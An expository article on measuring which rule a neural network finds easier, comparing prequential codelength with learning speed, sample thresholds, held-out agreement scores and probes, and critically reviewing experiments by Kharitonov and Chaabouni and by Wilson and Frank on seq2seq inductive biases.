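# Measuring which rule a neural network finds easier: codelength compared with learning speed, sample counts, held-out behavior and probes

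## How to ask which rule a network finds easier

The examples used to train a neural network rarely determine which mapping from inputs to outputs it should learn. For instance, if f(3) = 6, then f(4) is 6 if f always returns 6, 7 if f adds 3, and 8 if f doubles its input. *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) uses this example to open a study of sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another. Kharitonov and Chaabouni add that f(4) could be any number, because for each number there is a function that returns 6 for 3 and that number for 4.

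A trained network still returns an output for 4. If networks started from different random seeds consistently return 8, the single training example can't explain why, so the cause must be the network or the way it was trained. This is called inductive bias, a learner's systematic preference for one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. "Preference" here means only a regularity in the outputs. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's classic definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than their consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that some such basis is unavoidable, because consistency alone never picks out one generalization.

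The bias has several sources. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists architectures, optimizers, loss functions and regularizers, and *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) stresses the initial weights. So asking which rule "a network" finds easier is a little misleading, because the bias belongs to the learner, meaning the network together with its initial weights and training procedure.

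To study the bias, a researcher writes down a few candidate rules, which are input-output mappings that might explain the training data. In the puzzle, these are constant 6, add 3 and double. The researcher also needs disambiguating inputs, which are held-out inputs on which the candidate rules give different outputs. The number 4 works, but 3 does not, because all three rules give 6 there. The choice of candidates matters because a learner may follow a rule that isn't among them.

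### Log loss as a length

The networks considered here assign a probability to every possible output. Log loss is the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct output. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.30 when p is 0.1 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The probability of several outputs in a row is the product of the probabilities assigned to each, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the losses add up over a data set.

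In information theory, the same number is also a code length. Suppose a sender transmits the outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs, and both have the same probability model. Then there is a code that uses −ln p nats for an output of probability p, where a nat is the unit of length for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Rounding adds at most one bit for the whole sequence (Blier and Ollivier, 2018, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*). Researchers compute the length from the probabilities without building the compressed file.

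But the sender and receiver must hold the same model. A network that has learned the rule would let the sender encode the outputs in few bits, but the receiver can't train that network without the outputs. The sender could transmit the weights first, but Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, roughly 200 times as many as it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) with no model. Measured this way, almost any network looks extremely complicated, whatever rule it has learned.

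### The prequential code

The prequential ("predictive sequential") code avoids the problem by never sending weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, credit it to Jorma Rissanen, who founded the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. Blier and Ollivier trace the underlying approach to the statistician A. P. Dawid.

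The sender and the receiver first agree on the learner. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), both have the architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer and its settings, and all the inputs. Only the sender has the outputs. The two must also share a random seed so that their training runs come out identical.

The untrained learner assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for the first input, and the sender encodes the true output at a cost of −ln p. The receiver decodes it with an identical copy of the learner. Both sides now know the first input-output pair, so both train on it and arrive at the same network. That network sets the price of the second output. Both then retrain on two pairs, which sets the price of the third, and so on to the end of the data. In symbols, for a data set D of n pairs,

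$$L(D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the learner after training on the first i − 1 pairs and $p_0$ is the learner before any training. This sum is the prequential codelength. Some papers call it the description length or MDL.

Codelength measures ease because a learner that picks up a rule sooner needs fewer bits to encode the outputs. If it learns the rule after five examples, about five outputs take many bits and the rest take almost none. If it needs five hundred examples, many more outputs add substantially to the codelength. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model as one that a learner acquires from few samples. Noise in the outputs adds bits on every example, and no amount of training removes them. A rule like doubling fixes its output exactly, so the loss can fall to zero and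 the whole codelength is due to learning the rule.

To compare candidate rules, Kharitonov and Chaabouni compute the codelength once per rule. Each run starts with the ambiguous training set, followed by the held-out inputs labeled with the outputs of the rule being tested. Both rules give the same outputs on the training set, so it adds the same length to both totals and doesn't affect the comparison. They count the learner as biased toward the rule with the shorter total. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which continues a string the way the shortest program that produces it would, inspired the method. No general procedure can find that shortest program, but it is possible to compute a codelength under a particular learner.

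### A worked example

Suppose a learner has already trained on ambiguous data, and three disambiguating inputs remain. Each input has two possible outputs, and rules A and B always give opposite ones. When the sender transmits rule A's outputs, the learner gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 as it trains on them. When the sender starts over and transmits rule B's outputs, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6.

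| | First output | Second output | Third output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, nats | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.97 |
| Rule B, nats | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 2.81 |

Rule A is cheaper by about 1.85 nats. Translated back into probabilities, the learner gave rule A's three outputs a joint probability of 0.38 and rule B's a joint probability of 0.06, a ratio of a bit more than six. (The third probabilities, 0.95 and 0.6, don't sum to 1 because they come from two different networks. By then one has trained on two of A's outputs and the other on two of B's.)

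A useful baseline is a model that gives every output a probability of 0.5 and never learns. Its codelength is 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 nats, which is shorter than the learner's codelength for rule B. Most of the learner's excess comes from the second output, where it has seen one example of B and still puts 0.8 on A's answer. By the third output, the learner gives the correct answer more than half the probability under either rule, so an accuracy score would mark both as correct, although their codelengths still differ.

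### Blocks, order and training procedure

The exact formula asks for a new training run after every example. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, that would mean tens of thousands of runs. Researchers therefore cut the data into blocks and retrain only at the boundaries. With boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$, the codelength becomes

$$L(D) = -\sum_{s=0}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \ln p_{t_s}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

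so that one network prices every output in a block. Blocks of one example give back the original formula. Blier and Ollivier send the first eight MNIST labels with equal probability for all ten digits, then retrain at 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 examples: thirteen runs in all. Marty and colleagues also let the blocks grow exponentially, and at each boundary they train a fresh network from random initial weights. The approximation has a price. The last output in a block pays the rate of a network that has seen none of the rest of that block, so coarse blocks will usually lengthen the code, and totals from different block schemes aren't comparable.

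The total also depends on the order of the examples, because the learner is nearly untrained when it predicts the first ones. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that random shuffling adds variance without changing the expected value. They advise using the same ordering in every comparison or averaging over several orderings. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the variance can be large on small data sets.

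Codelength also depends on the training procedure, which affects every probability in the sum. Donoway and colleagues describe a variant without retraining, in which a single network encodes each batch of examples before updating on it, so the codelength can be computed from the log of the first pass through the data. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, also keep updating one network but replay earlier examples during training. These procedures need not give the same codelength, even for the same architecture and rule. Blier and Ollivier describe another effect of training, in which a large network may overfit the first few examples, use more bits on the next ones than coin-flip guessing would, and take a long time to make up for the excess. Because a codelength depends on both the rule and the learner, two rules can be compared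 fairly only under the same procedure.

### Four other measures

To use codelength to measure which rule a network finds easier, researchers hold the learner, the inputs and their order fixed and vary the rule that supplies the outputs. They have four other common ways of looking for the same bias, and each holds something different fixed.

Learning speed is how quickly loss falls or accuracy rises when the training data follow a given rule. For each rule, the researcher keeps the learner and data set fixed and varies the amount of training. Training can be measured in examples, gradient steps (single updates of the weights) or epochs (full passes through the data). It is important to state the unit, because a second epoch adds steps but no new examples.

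To measure the sample threshold, the researcher chooses a held-out loss ε, trains on larger and larger sets, and reports the smallest number of examples at which the loss is at or below ε. Whitney and colleagues call this number ε sample complexity and read it off the loss-data curve, which plots held-out loss against the number of training examples.

A test of held-out behavior keeps the training data fixed and ambiguous between the rules. After training, the researcher gives the network inputs on which the rules disagree and checks which rule its outputs match. The score may be the share of these inputs on which one network matches a rule, or the share of random seeds whose networks match it on every input.

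Probe extractability is how easily a small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict some property of the input from a network's internal representations. The researcher freezes the network's weights while training the probe, so extractability concerns what the network has already represented. The researcher can vary the property, or the layer or network that supplies the representations. Voita and Titov measure extractability with the same prequential code, with the probe as the learner.

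### Two different questions

A researcher may want to know what a learner does when the data are ambiguous, or how readily it learns a rule once the data favor that rule. These are separate questions. A rule that the learner picks up quickly may often be the one it follows when the data are ambiguous, but the definitions don't guarantee this.

Held-out behavior shows which rule a network follows when the training data fit more than one. Learning speed and the sample threshold measure how readily the network learns a particular rule, at least when the training data follow that rule and exclude the others. A probe is closer to these two measures, because its training labels single out one property. However, the probe does the learning, and the network's outputs may not depend on a property that the probe reads easily.

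Codelength combines a learner's bias under ambiguity with how quickly it learns each rule afterward. In the worked example, the learner had seen only ambiguous data when it predicted the first disambiguating output, and it gave each rule's output a probability of 0.5. It had no bias between A and B at that point, so the entire gap of 1.85 nats came from learning A faster afterward. Suppose a second learner gives rule A's outputs a probability of 0.99 each time, but gives rule B's 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. The codelength is 0.03 nats for rule A and 4.63 nats for rule B, a much wider gap, and nearly all of it comes from the first output. This learner strongly favors A under ambiguity but needs only one counterexample to switch to B.

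Block size also affects what the codelength measures. Kharitonov and Chaabouni observe that if all the held-out outputs go into a single block, the codelength is the log loss of the trained learner on the held-out data. That is a graded version of the behavioral test and contains no information about learning speed. With smaller blocks, the codelength also reflects learning speed.

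## Perfect agreement and codelength on four ambiguous tasks

Kharitonov and Chaabouni, whose number puzzle appears above, presented their study of small networks at the ICLR conference in 2021. In the main experiments, each network has one layer for reading the input string and one for writing the output string, and it trains from scratch on between 1 and 76 examples. The results may not carry over to large pretrained language models. But because the networks are so small, the researchers could retrain one after nearly every held-out example, which makes the study useful for comparing codelength with a plain behavioral test.

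### The tasks

In the counting task, the network trains on one pair, with the letter a repeated l times as input and the letter b repeated l times as output, where l is 10, 20, 30 or 40. The counting rule is to write one b for every a, and the memorization rule is to write l b's whatever the input. The held-out inputs are up to ten letters shorter or longer than the training input.

The arithmetic task also has one training pair, but the output is twice as long as the input. Three rules fit this pair. If the training input has 10 letters and the held-out input has 12, multiplication by two gives 24 letters, addition of ten gives 22, and memorization gives 20. The training input has 5, 10, 15 or 20 letters, and held-out inputs are at most three letters shorter or longer.

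The hierarchical-or-linear task has four training strings, each made of four copies of one letter, then a middle letter, then four more copies of the first letter. The correct output is the middle letter, so aaaabaaaa gives b. The middle letter is also the fifth letter. A hierarchical rule returns the middle of any string, and a linear rule always returns the fifth letter. Shorter and longer strings tell them apart: in aabaa the middle letter is b and the fifth is a. (When all the letters are the same, both rules give the same answer, so only half of the held-out strings are disambiguating.)

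The composition task has 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol. The word "thrice" before an input symbol means that its output symbol appears three times. Training covers all 40 plain symbols and M of the "thrice" inputs, where M is 6, 24 or 36. On the remaining "thrice" inputs, the composition rule gives three copies and the memorization rule gives one. A network that always ignored "thrice" would not fit the training data, so the memorization rule includes the M training cases as exceptions.

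### How the networks trained and how the researchers scored them

Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared four architectures. Two are LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string symbol by symbol and carry a memory forward. One of these also has attention, which lets the output layer use every position of the input and not just the final memory. The third is a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same narrow filters at every position, and the fourth is a Transformer, which is built mainly from attention. The researchers trained every network for 3,000 epochs with all its examples in one batch, so each epoch was one gradient step, and repeated each setting with 100 random seeds.

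Their behavioral score is the fraction of perfect agreement, or FPA. After training on the ambiguous set, each network outputs its most probable next symbol at every step. The FPA for a rule is the share of seeds whose outputs match that rule exactly on every held-out input.

To compute a rule's codelength, the researchers send the ambiguous training set as the first block but don't count its length in the total. They then send the rule's outputs for the held-out inputs in random order, one at a time (in blocks of four for the hierarchical task). After each block, they retrain the network from the same initial weights on everything sent so far. They average the total over seeds and use a paired t-test to check whether two rules' codelengths differ, with a cutoff of p < 0.001.

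Their caption describes the codelength as an average across examples and seeds, but the formula is a sum over examples. The reported values only make sense as sums, because one entry is 157.55 nats for single-symbol outputs, and an average that high would imply a probability of around e⁻¹⁵⁷ for each output.

### Where the two measures agree

The table gives a selection of the results. An asterisk marks the shorter codelength when the difference between the two rules is significant.

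| Rules A / B | Training data | Network | FPA, A | FPA, B | Nats, A | Nats, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting / memorization | Length 40 | LSTM, no attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01* | 97.51 |
| Counting / memorization | Length 20 | LSTM, no attention | 0.07 | 0.00 | 2.49* | 55.67 |
| Counting / memorization | Length 10 | LSTM, no attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 88.27 | 48.67* |
| Hierarchical / linear | Depth 4 | LSTM, no attention | 0.05 | 0.00 | 31.04* | 61.84 |
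| Hierarchical / linear | Depth 4 | CNN | 0.00 | 1.00 | 202.64 | 0.00* |
| Hierarchical / linear | Depth 4 | Transformer | 0.69 | 0.00 | 4.84* | 35.04 |
| Composition / memorization | M = 6 | CNN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 131.63 | 29.66* |
| Composition / memorization | M = 36 | CNN | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.44* | 49.92 |
| Composition / memorization | M = 36 | LSTM, no attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.65 | 38.55 |
| Composition / memorization | M = 36 | Transformer | 0.00 | 0.82 | 147.83 | 6.36* |

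Two of these entries conflict with other parts of the paper. Kharitonov and Chaabouni list the Transformer's hierarchical codelength as 4.84 nats in their table but 1.21 in the text. The table's number is exactly four times the text's, and their dropout results list the same hierarchical-or-linear runs at a quarter of the main table's values, so the mismatch is probably one of scale. The Transformer's FPA for memorization at M = 36 is 0.82 in the main table but 0.00 in the appendix, which lists the same codelengths as the main table, so one of the two FPA values must be a mistake.

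FPA and codelength agree most clearly in the first row. After training on one example of length 40, every seed of the LSTM without attention counted perfectly on all the held-out lengths. The codelength was close to zero for the counting outputs and 97.51 nats for the memorization outputs. The CNN and the Transformer favored memorization at every training length, with an FPA for memorization above 0.90.

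In the arithmetic task, the LSTM's rule depends on the length l of its one training example. Without attention, 95% of seeds followed addition at l = 10 (codelength 0.68 nats), and 94% followed multiplication at l = 20 (0.31 nats). Kharitonov and Chaabouni extended the task to outputs three times as long as the input, where the candidate rules include adding 2l to the input length m, adding l to 2m, and tripling m. The same LSTM most often followed the first rule at l = 5, the second at l = 10, and the third at l = 15 and 20. In each case, the rule it followed most often also had the shortest codelength. The three rules add 2l, l and nothing, respectively, so longer training examples seem to favor rules that add less. The researchers call this extension preliminary.

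In the main results, whenever one rule has the highest FPA, it also has the shortest codelength. If this were always true and FPA always gave an answer, there would be little reason to do all the retraining that codelength requires.

### Where FPA is zero for every rule

FPA often fails to distinguish between the candidate rules. It is zero for every candidate in nine combinations of network and training data, and codelength shows a significant difference in eight of those.

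A rough calculation shows why zeros are so common. Suppose a network matches a rule on each of 20 held-out inputs independently with probability 0.9. It then matches all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. With probability 0.8 per input, this falls to about 0.01, or roughly one perfect match in a hundred seeds. Real errors aren't independent, but a network can still be fairly close to a rule and score zero, because it has to match the rule on every input.

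The LSTM without attention at training length 10 is one such case. No seed agreed perfectly with either rule. The codelengths are 88.27 nats for counting and 48.67 for memorization, so the network leans toward memorization at this length, the reverse of its behavior at length 40. At length 20, FPA for counting rises only to 0.07, but the codelength for counting is already down to 2.49 nats. Most of the change in codelength has happened by length 20, whereas FPA jumps to 0.97 between lengths 20 and 30, which makes the bias seem to appear suddenly.

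For the CNN with six compositional examples, both FPAs are again zero, and the codelengths are 131.63 nats for composition and 29.66 for memorization. With 24 examples, the codelengths are 13.75 nats for composition and 84.55 for memorization. Codelength therefore shows the bias changing from memorization to composition with more data, while FPA shows only the bias toward composition at 24 examples.

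A shorter codelength doesn't mean that the network follows the rule. On the hierarchical-or-linear task, the LSTM without attention has a codelength of 31.04 nats for the hierarchical rule and 61.84 for the linear one. Kharitonov and Chaabouni take this as confirming a hierarchical preference, though only 5% of seeds display it perfectly. There are 16 held-out strings at the four new depths, so a code that gave a and b equal probability would need 16 × 0.693 = 11.1 nats. The LSTM needs almost three times as much for the hierarchical rule, so it must often put high probability on the wrong answer under that rule, even with retraining. The Transformer needs only 4.84 nats. Both networks have a shorter codelength for the hierarchical rule, but the LSTM fits both rules poorly.

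### Cases that codelength leaves open

The last of the nine cases is the LSTM without attention after 36 compositional examples. Its codelength is 42.65 nats for composition and 38.55 for memorization. The difference isn't significant, so these totals don't show which rule the learner finds easier.

The two rules in this task also prescribe outputs of different lengths, which complicates the comparison. Composition requires three symbols and an end marker, while memorization requires one symbol and an end marker. A model that gave equal probability to all 40 output symbols and the end marker would need about 59 nats for the four remaining composition outputs and about 30 for the four remaining memorization outputs. The LSTM's codelength is below this baseline for composition and above it for memorization, although its total is shorter for memorization. The near tie therefore partly reflects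 the difference in output length. The CNN's preference for memorization at M = 6 holds after accounting for length, since its codelength is about 12% of the baseline for memorization and 26% for composition. The other three tasks don't have this problem because their rules prescribe outputs of equal length on average.

Averaging codelength over seeds can also hide differences between seeds that FPA shows. In the arithmetic task at length 10, the LSTM with attention has FPAs of 0.40 for addition, 0.28 for multiplication and 0.18 for memorization, so most seeds followed some rule exactly, but different seeds followed different rules. The mean codelengths are 13.69, 18.16 and 26.44 nats, with no significant winner, and a hundred networks that each had no clear bias toward any rule could produce similar means. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found a related split in grammar learning, where linear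 and hierarchical rules compete during training and only runs that settle fully on one of them behave stably on disambiguating inputs.

An average is also sensitive to a few bad runs. At length 40, the codelength for counting is 0.01 nats for the LSTM without attention and 7.84 for the LSTM with attention, although their FPAs are 1.00 and 0.99. Kharitonov and Chaabouni offer this as an example of codelength's sensitivity and conclude that the network without attention has the stronger counting bias. They may be right, but one seed at 784 nats and 99 seeds at zero would also give a mean of 7.84. At length 30, where slightly fewer seeds of the network with attention count perfectly, its mean is only 1.14 nats. The median or the spread across seeds would help show whether a few runs account for the difference.

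The appendix contains some results where the two measures give opposite rankings of the rules. With ten layers instead of one, 47% of the LSTMs without attention memorized perfectly and 6% counted perfectly, yet counting had the shorter mean codelength, 16.89 nats against 22.02 (not a significant difference). In a Transformer variant built like decoder-only language models, a tenth of the seeds followed composition perfectly and none followed memorization, but memorization had the significantly shorter codelength, 57.94 against 96.52. These exceptions make the paper's summary, that codelength agrees with accuracy and adds nuance, a little too strong.

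### Where the extra sensitivity comes from

Unlike FPA, codelength uses the probabilities a network assigns, not only its top choice, and lets the network keep learning as the held-out outputs arrive. Either difference could explain why codelength gives a graded result where FPA gives two zeros.

The two parts are easy to separate on paper. Let $H_C$ be the cost of sending all the held-out outputs of rule C in a single block, priced by a network that has seen only the ambiguous training set T:

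$$H_C = -\sum_{i} \ln p_T\big(C(x_i) \mid x_i\big)$$

This is the one-block codelength from the previous section, also known as held-out cross-entropy, and it needs no retraining. If a network gives a rule's outputs a probability of 0.4 each, the top choice may be something else every time and FPA will be zero, but $H_C$ is much lower than it would be at a probability of 0.01. Now let $G_C = H_C - L_C$ be the number of nats that retraining saves, where $L_C$ is the codelength with small blocks. For two rules A and B,

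$$L_A - L_B = (H_A - H_B) - (G_A - G_B)$$

The first bracket is about behavior under ambiguity, and the second is about how readily the network learns each rule afterward. Kharitonov and Chaabouni recognize both, and connect the second to the learning-speed measures in earlier work by Chaabouni and colleagues, but their published totals don't separate the two.

For the clearest results this hardly matters. Every term in a codelength is zero or more, so no term can exceed the total. When the LSTM's counting total is 0.01 nats, the first held-out output must have contributed 0.01 nats or less on average. At that point the network had been trained only on its one ambiguous example, so it already favored counting. Totals in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, and FPA tends to be zero there too. At length 10, the LSTM's totals are 88.27 nats for counting and 48.67 for memorization.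 The trained network may already have given more probability to the memorized output, or it may have treated both rules alike at first and then learned a constant output sooner than a count.

The totals also mix the two components in different proportions across tasks, and even within one task. In the counting task, about twenty outputs follow the training example, and only the first has its codelength computed by a network trained on purely ambiguous data. In the composition task, the share is one in 34 with six examples and one in four with 36.

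The problem is most visible on SCAN, a larger benchmark of commands and action sequences. The networks trained on 14,670 commands in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs appeared in full combinations. The 7,706 test commands combined "jump" with other words. FPA would have been zero throughout, so the researchers used the share of sequences that were entirely correct. For both LSTMs and the Transformer, even this score rounded to 0.00 under composition and under memorization. Codelength clearly favored composition, with 8,300 nats against 45,000 for memorization in the LSTM without attention, and 7,300 against 23,700 in the Transformer. Kharitonov and Chaabouni infer that a preference for memorization is not why these networks fail on SCAN.

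That inference may be right, but each block contained 1,024 examples, so only the first block, about 13% of the test set, was encoded by networks that had seen no combinations with "jump". The networks that encoded the rest had already trained on at least 1,024 disambiguating examples. A network that already handles combinations with every other verb should learn to add one more verb more easily than it learns to treat "jump" as a permanent exception. Composition could therefore have the shorter total codelength only because it is easier to learn from those examples, whatever the networks do before they see any. Reporting the first block's codelength separately would show whether the networks favor composition before that point.

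In the smaller tasks, the original runs already contain the same information, so no further training would be necessary. The researchers sent the outputs in random order, so the first block is a random sample of the held-out set. Its average codelength, multiplied by the number of blocks, estimates $H_C$.

They came closest to separating the ingredients in an experiment with 1,000 input symbols. They trained networks from scratch on 10, 20, 30 and more compositional examples, and measured the average loss on the remaining composition outputs each time. The starting height of the resulting loss-data curve reflects what the network does with very little evidence, and its fall reflects learnability. The CNN started low and was almost at zero after 20 examples. The Transformer barely improved, with large differences between seeds. The LSTM without attention started worse than the Transformer,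 overtook it after 120 examples, and came close to zero beyond 600. Which of these two networks had the lower total loss would depend on how many examples the total included. The experiment covers only the composition rule, so it can't show how quickly the same networks would have learned memorization.

### How much the results depend on the network's size

Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers, the hidden size (the width of the internal layers) and the embedding size (the length of the vector that stands for each symbol), using 20 seeds per setting. Across 136 settings, the bias switched from one rule to another only three times. An LSTM with a smaller hidden size and an LSTM with three layers switched from multiplication to addition, and a Transformer with a large embedding switched from memorization to composition.

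The count of three switches in 136 can make the results look more stable than they are, because it leaves out cases that start without a significant preference. One is the LSTM without attention after 36 compositional examples. With the main experiments' embedding size of 16, neither measure shows a significant preference. With a size of 64, 95% of seeds follow composition perfectly, and the codelengths are 0.11 nats for composition and 31.44 for memorization, which is one of the clearest results in the study.

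The 136 settings also exclude changes to dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. The main experiments used a high dropout probability of 0.5. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested 0.2 and 0 separately, in 32 more settings. By the same standard, these add three switches, all in LSTMs with dropout turned off. For example, the LSTM without attention follows the counting rule at dropout 0.5 (0.01 nats for counting against 97.51 for memorization) but leans toward memorization at dropout 0 (56.23 against 16.52). So these networks are far more sensitive to dropout than to size.

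The researchers conclude that less dropout makes memorization more likely. This fits the LSTMs, but in the counting task, dropout raises the share of seeds that memorize perfectly from 55% to 98% for the CNN and from 65% to 97% or more for the Transformer. None of these two networks' seeds count perfectly at any setting, and their codelength for memorization is at most 1.17 nats without dropout. The seeds that didn't memorize perfectly therefore probably made small errors, and small differences like these can change FPA a lot.

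The counting result is partly about length, since the test strings are longer or shorter than the training string. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a similar effect in much bigger networks. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, they report that dropout improves extrapolation to longer contexts, provided it is in the right place in the architecture, and that weight decay, another common regularizer, can make extrapolation worse.

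### The dispute over dropout and hierarchical rules

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also use dropout to explain a conflict with earlier work. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear rule. The rules give different questions for a sentence such as "my dogs that can't swim can run", which has two auxiliary verbs. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front ("can my dogs that can't swim run?"), and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence ("can't my dogs that swim can run?").

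McCoy and colleagues ran into the same difficulty as FPA, because most networks made small unrelated errors and almost never produced a complete sentence that matched either rule. They therefore scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. In most architectures, that word was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. This method gives a graded behavioral score without retraining, but it only works when a single word is enough to distinguish the rules' outputs.

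The LSTMs were strongly linear by this score, with a median share of hierarchical first words between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the type of attention. Another recurrent network, the GRU, reached 0.78 with one type of attention but fell to 0.00 on a second task about verb agreement. Only a network built around the correct parse tree of each sentence was hierarchical on both tasks, scoring 0.99 and 0.94. Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who found the opposite bias in LSTMs, point out that McCoy and colleagues used a dropout probability of 0.1, and say that LSTMs shift to linear behavior when dropout is low.

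Their own numbers only partly support this explanation. Without dropout, the LSTM without attention needs 16.38 nats for the hierarchical rule and 17.72 for the linear one, and the LSTM with attention needs 31.12 and 28.61 (on the smaller scale mentioned earlier). Neither difference is significant, and FPA is zero for both rules. Turning dropout off removes the hierarchical preference but doesn't produce a linear one, and the LSTMs of McCoy and colleagues had a very strong linear preference, so something else must contribute. The difference between the tasks is an obvious candidate, since "linear" means a fixed position in the letter strings but the first auxiliary, wherever it stands, in the sentences. Retraining the question-formation LSTMs at dropout 0.5 would test the dropout explanation directly.

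Dropout explains the conflicting results even less well for Transformers, which favored the hierarchical rule at all three dropout settings in the letter task. Yet *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) reports the opposite preference, and Mueller and Linzen (2023) cite it together with McCoy and colleagues as evidence that neither LSTMs nor Transformers generalize hierarchically when they learn sentence transformations from scratch. The training sentences may also matter. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, networks learned the hierarchical rule from sentences with one clause nested in the middle of another, and the linear rule from simpler sentences. The choice of candidate rules may matter too, since *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* found no hierarchical preference in Transformers in a later test that included a counting rule.

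## The same tasks with more candidate rules and partial agreement scores

In every disambiguating string of the original hierarchical-or-linear test, the middle letter is also the rarest. In aabaa, for example, b is in the middle and occurs only once. A network that returns the middle letter would therefore give the same answers on that test as one that returns the rarest letter.

For *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2023), the linguists Michael Wilson and Robert Frank trained the same four architectures on the same four strings, with 100 seeds each, and added this third candidate. Their counting rule is to output the letter that occurs least often but at least once. (It is unrelated to the rule in the earlier counting task.)

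### Three rules and two possible answers

To tell the rules apart, Wilson and Frank moved the odd letter away from the middle. Three five-letter strings show the effect.

| Input | Hierarchical (middle letter) | Linear (fifth letter) | Counting (rarest letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaab | a | b | b |

Together, the strings abaaa and aabaa separate all three rules. A hierarchical learner answers a to the first and b to the second, a linear learner answers a to both, and a counting learner answers b to both. A single string can't separate all three, because there are only two possible answers and at least two rules must share one.

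The formula in the paper puts m letters before the odd one and n letters after it, with m + n between 2 and 6. Some of these strings would have no middle letter or no fifth letter, so the formula probably contains an error. If m + n should be twice as large, the strings would have 5 to 13 letters, like those in the original test.

On the new strings, 79% of the Transformers followed the counting rule perfectly, and none followed the hierarchical or the linear rule. In the original test, 69% of the Transformers had matched the hierarchical rule, but those seeds necessarily matched the counting rule too. The CNNs still favored the linear rule, with an FPA of 0.84. The LSTMs had an FPA of zero for all three rules.

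### Why codelength could not reveal the missing rule

A codelength depends only on the learner and the labeled data. If two rules give the same output for every held-out input, the learner trains on the same pairs at every step and assigns the same probabilities, so the two codelengths are identical for any seed and any order of the examples. The Transformer's codelength of 4.84 nats for the hierarchical rule was therefore also its codelength for the counting rule, and using smaller blocks or more seeds could not have separated the two rules.

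New inputs solve this problem only if the researcher also computes a codelength for the new rule. Codelength can compare two rules even when a third dominates both, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni list as an advantage, but the comparison ranks only the two rules supplied and doesn't reveal the third.

The equal-probability baseline is a partial check on whether the list of candidate rules is complete. If every candidate takes more nats than the baseline, as both did for the original LSTMs, the list may be missing a rule. The check did not reveal the missing rule for the Transformers, because that rule gave the same answers as a listed one.

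### Partial agreement

The proportion of agreement is the share of held-out inputs on which one trained network matches a rule. A network that matches on 14 of 16 inputs scores 0.875 but adds nothing to the FPA.

Wilson and Frank used this score to compare the hierarchical and linear rules for the LSTMs. On strings where the two rules differ, the median network gave the hierarchical answer 87.5% of the time without attention and 75% with attention. Codelength had also favored the hierarchical rule. Because the proportion of agreement involves no retraining, it also shows that these networks already leaned toward hierarchical answers when they had seen only ambiguous data, which the codelength totals had not established.

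The counting rule complicates even this comparison. The hierarchical and linear rules give different answers when the odd letter is in the middle or in fifth place, but not both, and these two kinds of string are equally common. A network that learned to count would give the hierarchical answer when the odd letter is in the middle and the linear answer when it is in fifth place, so it would score 0.5. A network that scores 0.875 must give the hierarchical answer to at least three quarters of each kind, which counting can't explain. The evidence for the LSTM with attention is weaker because a network that scores 0.75 could give the hierarchical answer to only half the strings of one kind.

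The measures differ on whether the LSTM with or without attention has the stronger hierarchical preference. The original FPA was higher with attention (0.30 against 0.05), the codelength gap between the two rules was about 31 nats for both LSTMs, and the proportion of agreement was higher without attention. The test strings also differed, which may explain part of the conflict. Wilson and Frank did not compute codelengths, so their results can't be compared with codelengths on the same strings.

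The proportion of agreement retains how many answers match but discards how probable each one was. Suppose one network gives the hierarchical letter a probability of 0.51 on 14 strings and 0.49 on two, while another gives it 0.99 on 14 and 0.01 on two. The linear rule predicts the opposite letter each time. Both networks have an agreement of 0.875 and would count as zero toward FPA. If the sender transmits all 16 answers in one block, the results are:

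| Network | Hierarchical, nats | Linear, nats | Gap, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities near 0.5 | 10.85 | 11.33 | 0.48 |
| Probabilities near 0 or 1 | 9.35 | 64.49 | 55.14 |

One-block codelength therefore distinguishes a network that is nearly indifferent between rules from one with a strong preference. With smaller blocks, it would also measure how easily the network learns a rule as it sees more examples, which neither of the other scores measures. But codelength is a total, so it doesn't show which inputs the network got wrong, and those errors are often the best clue to a rule missing from the candidates.

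### Training strings of different lengths

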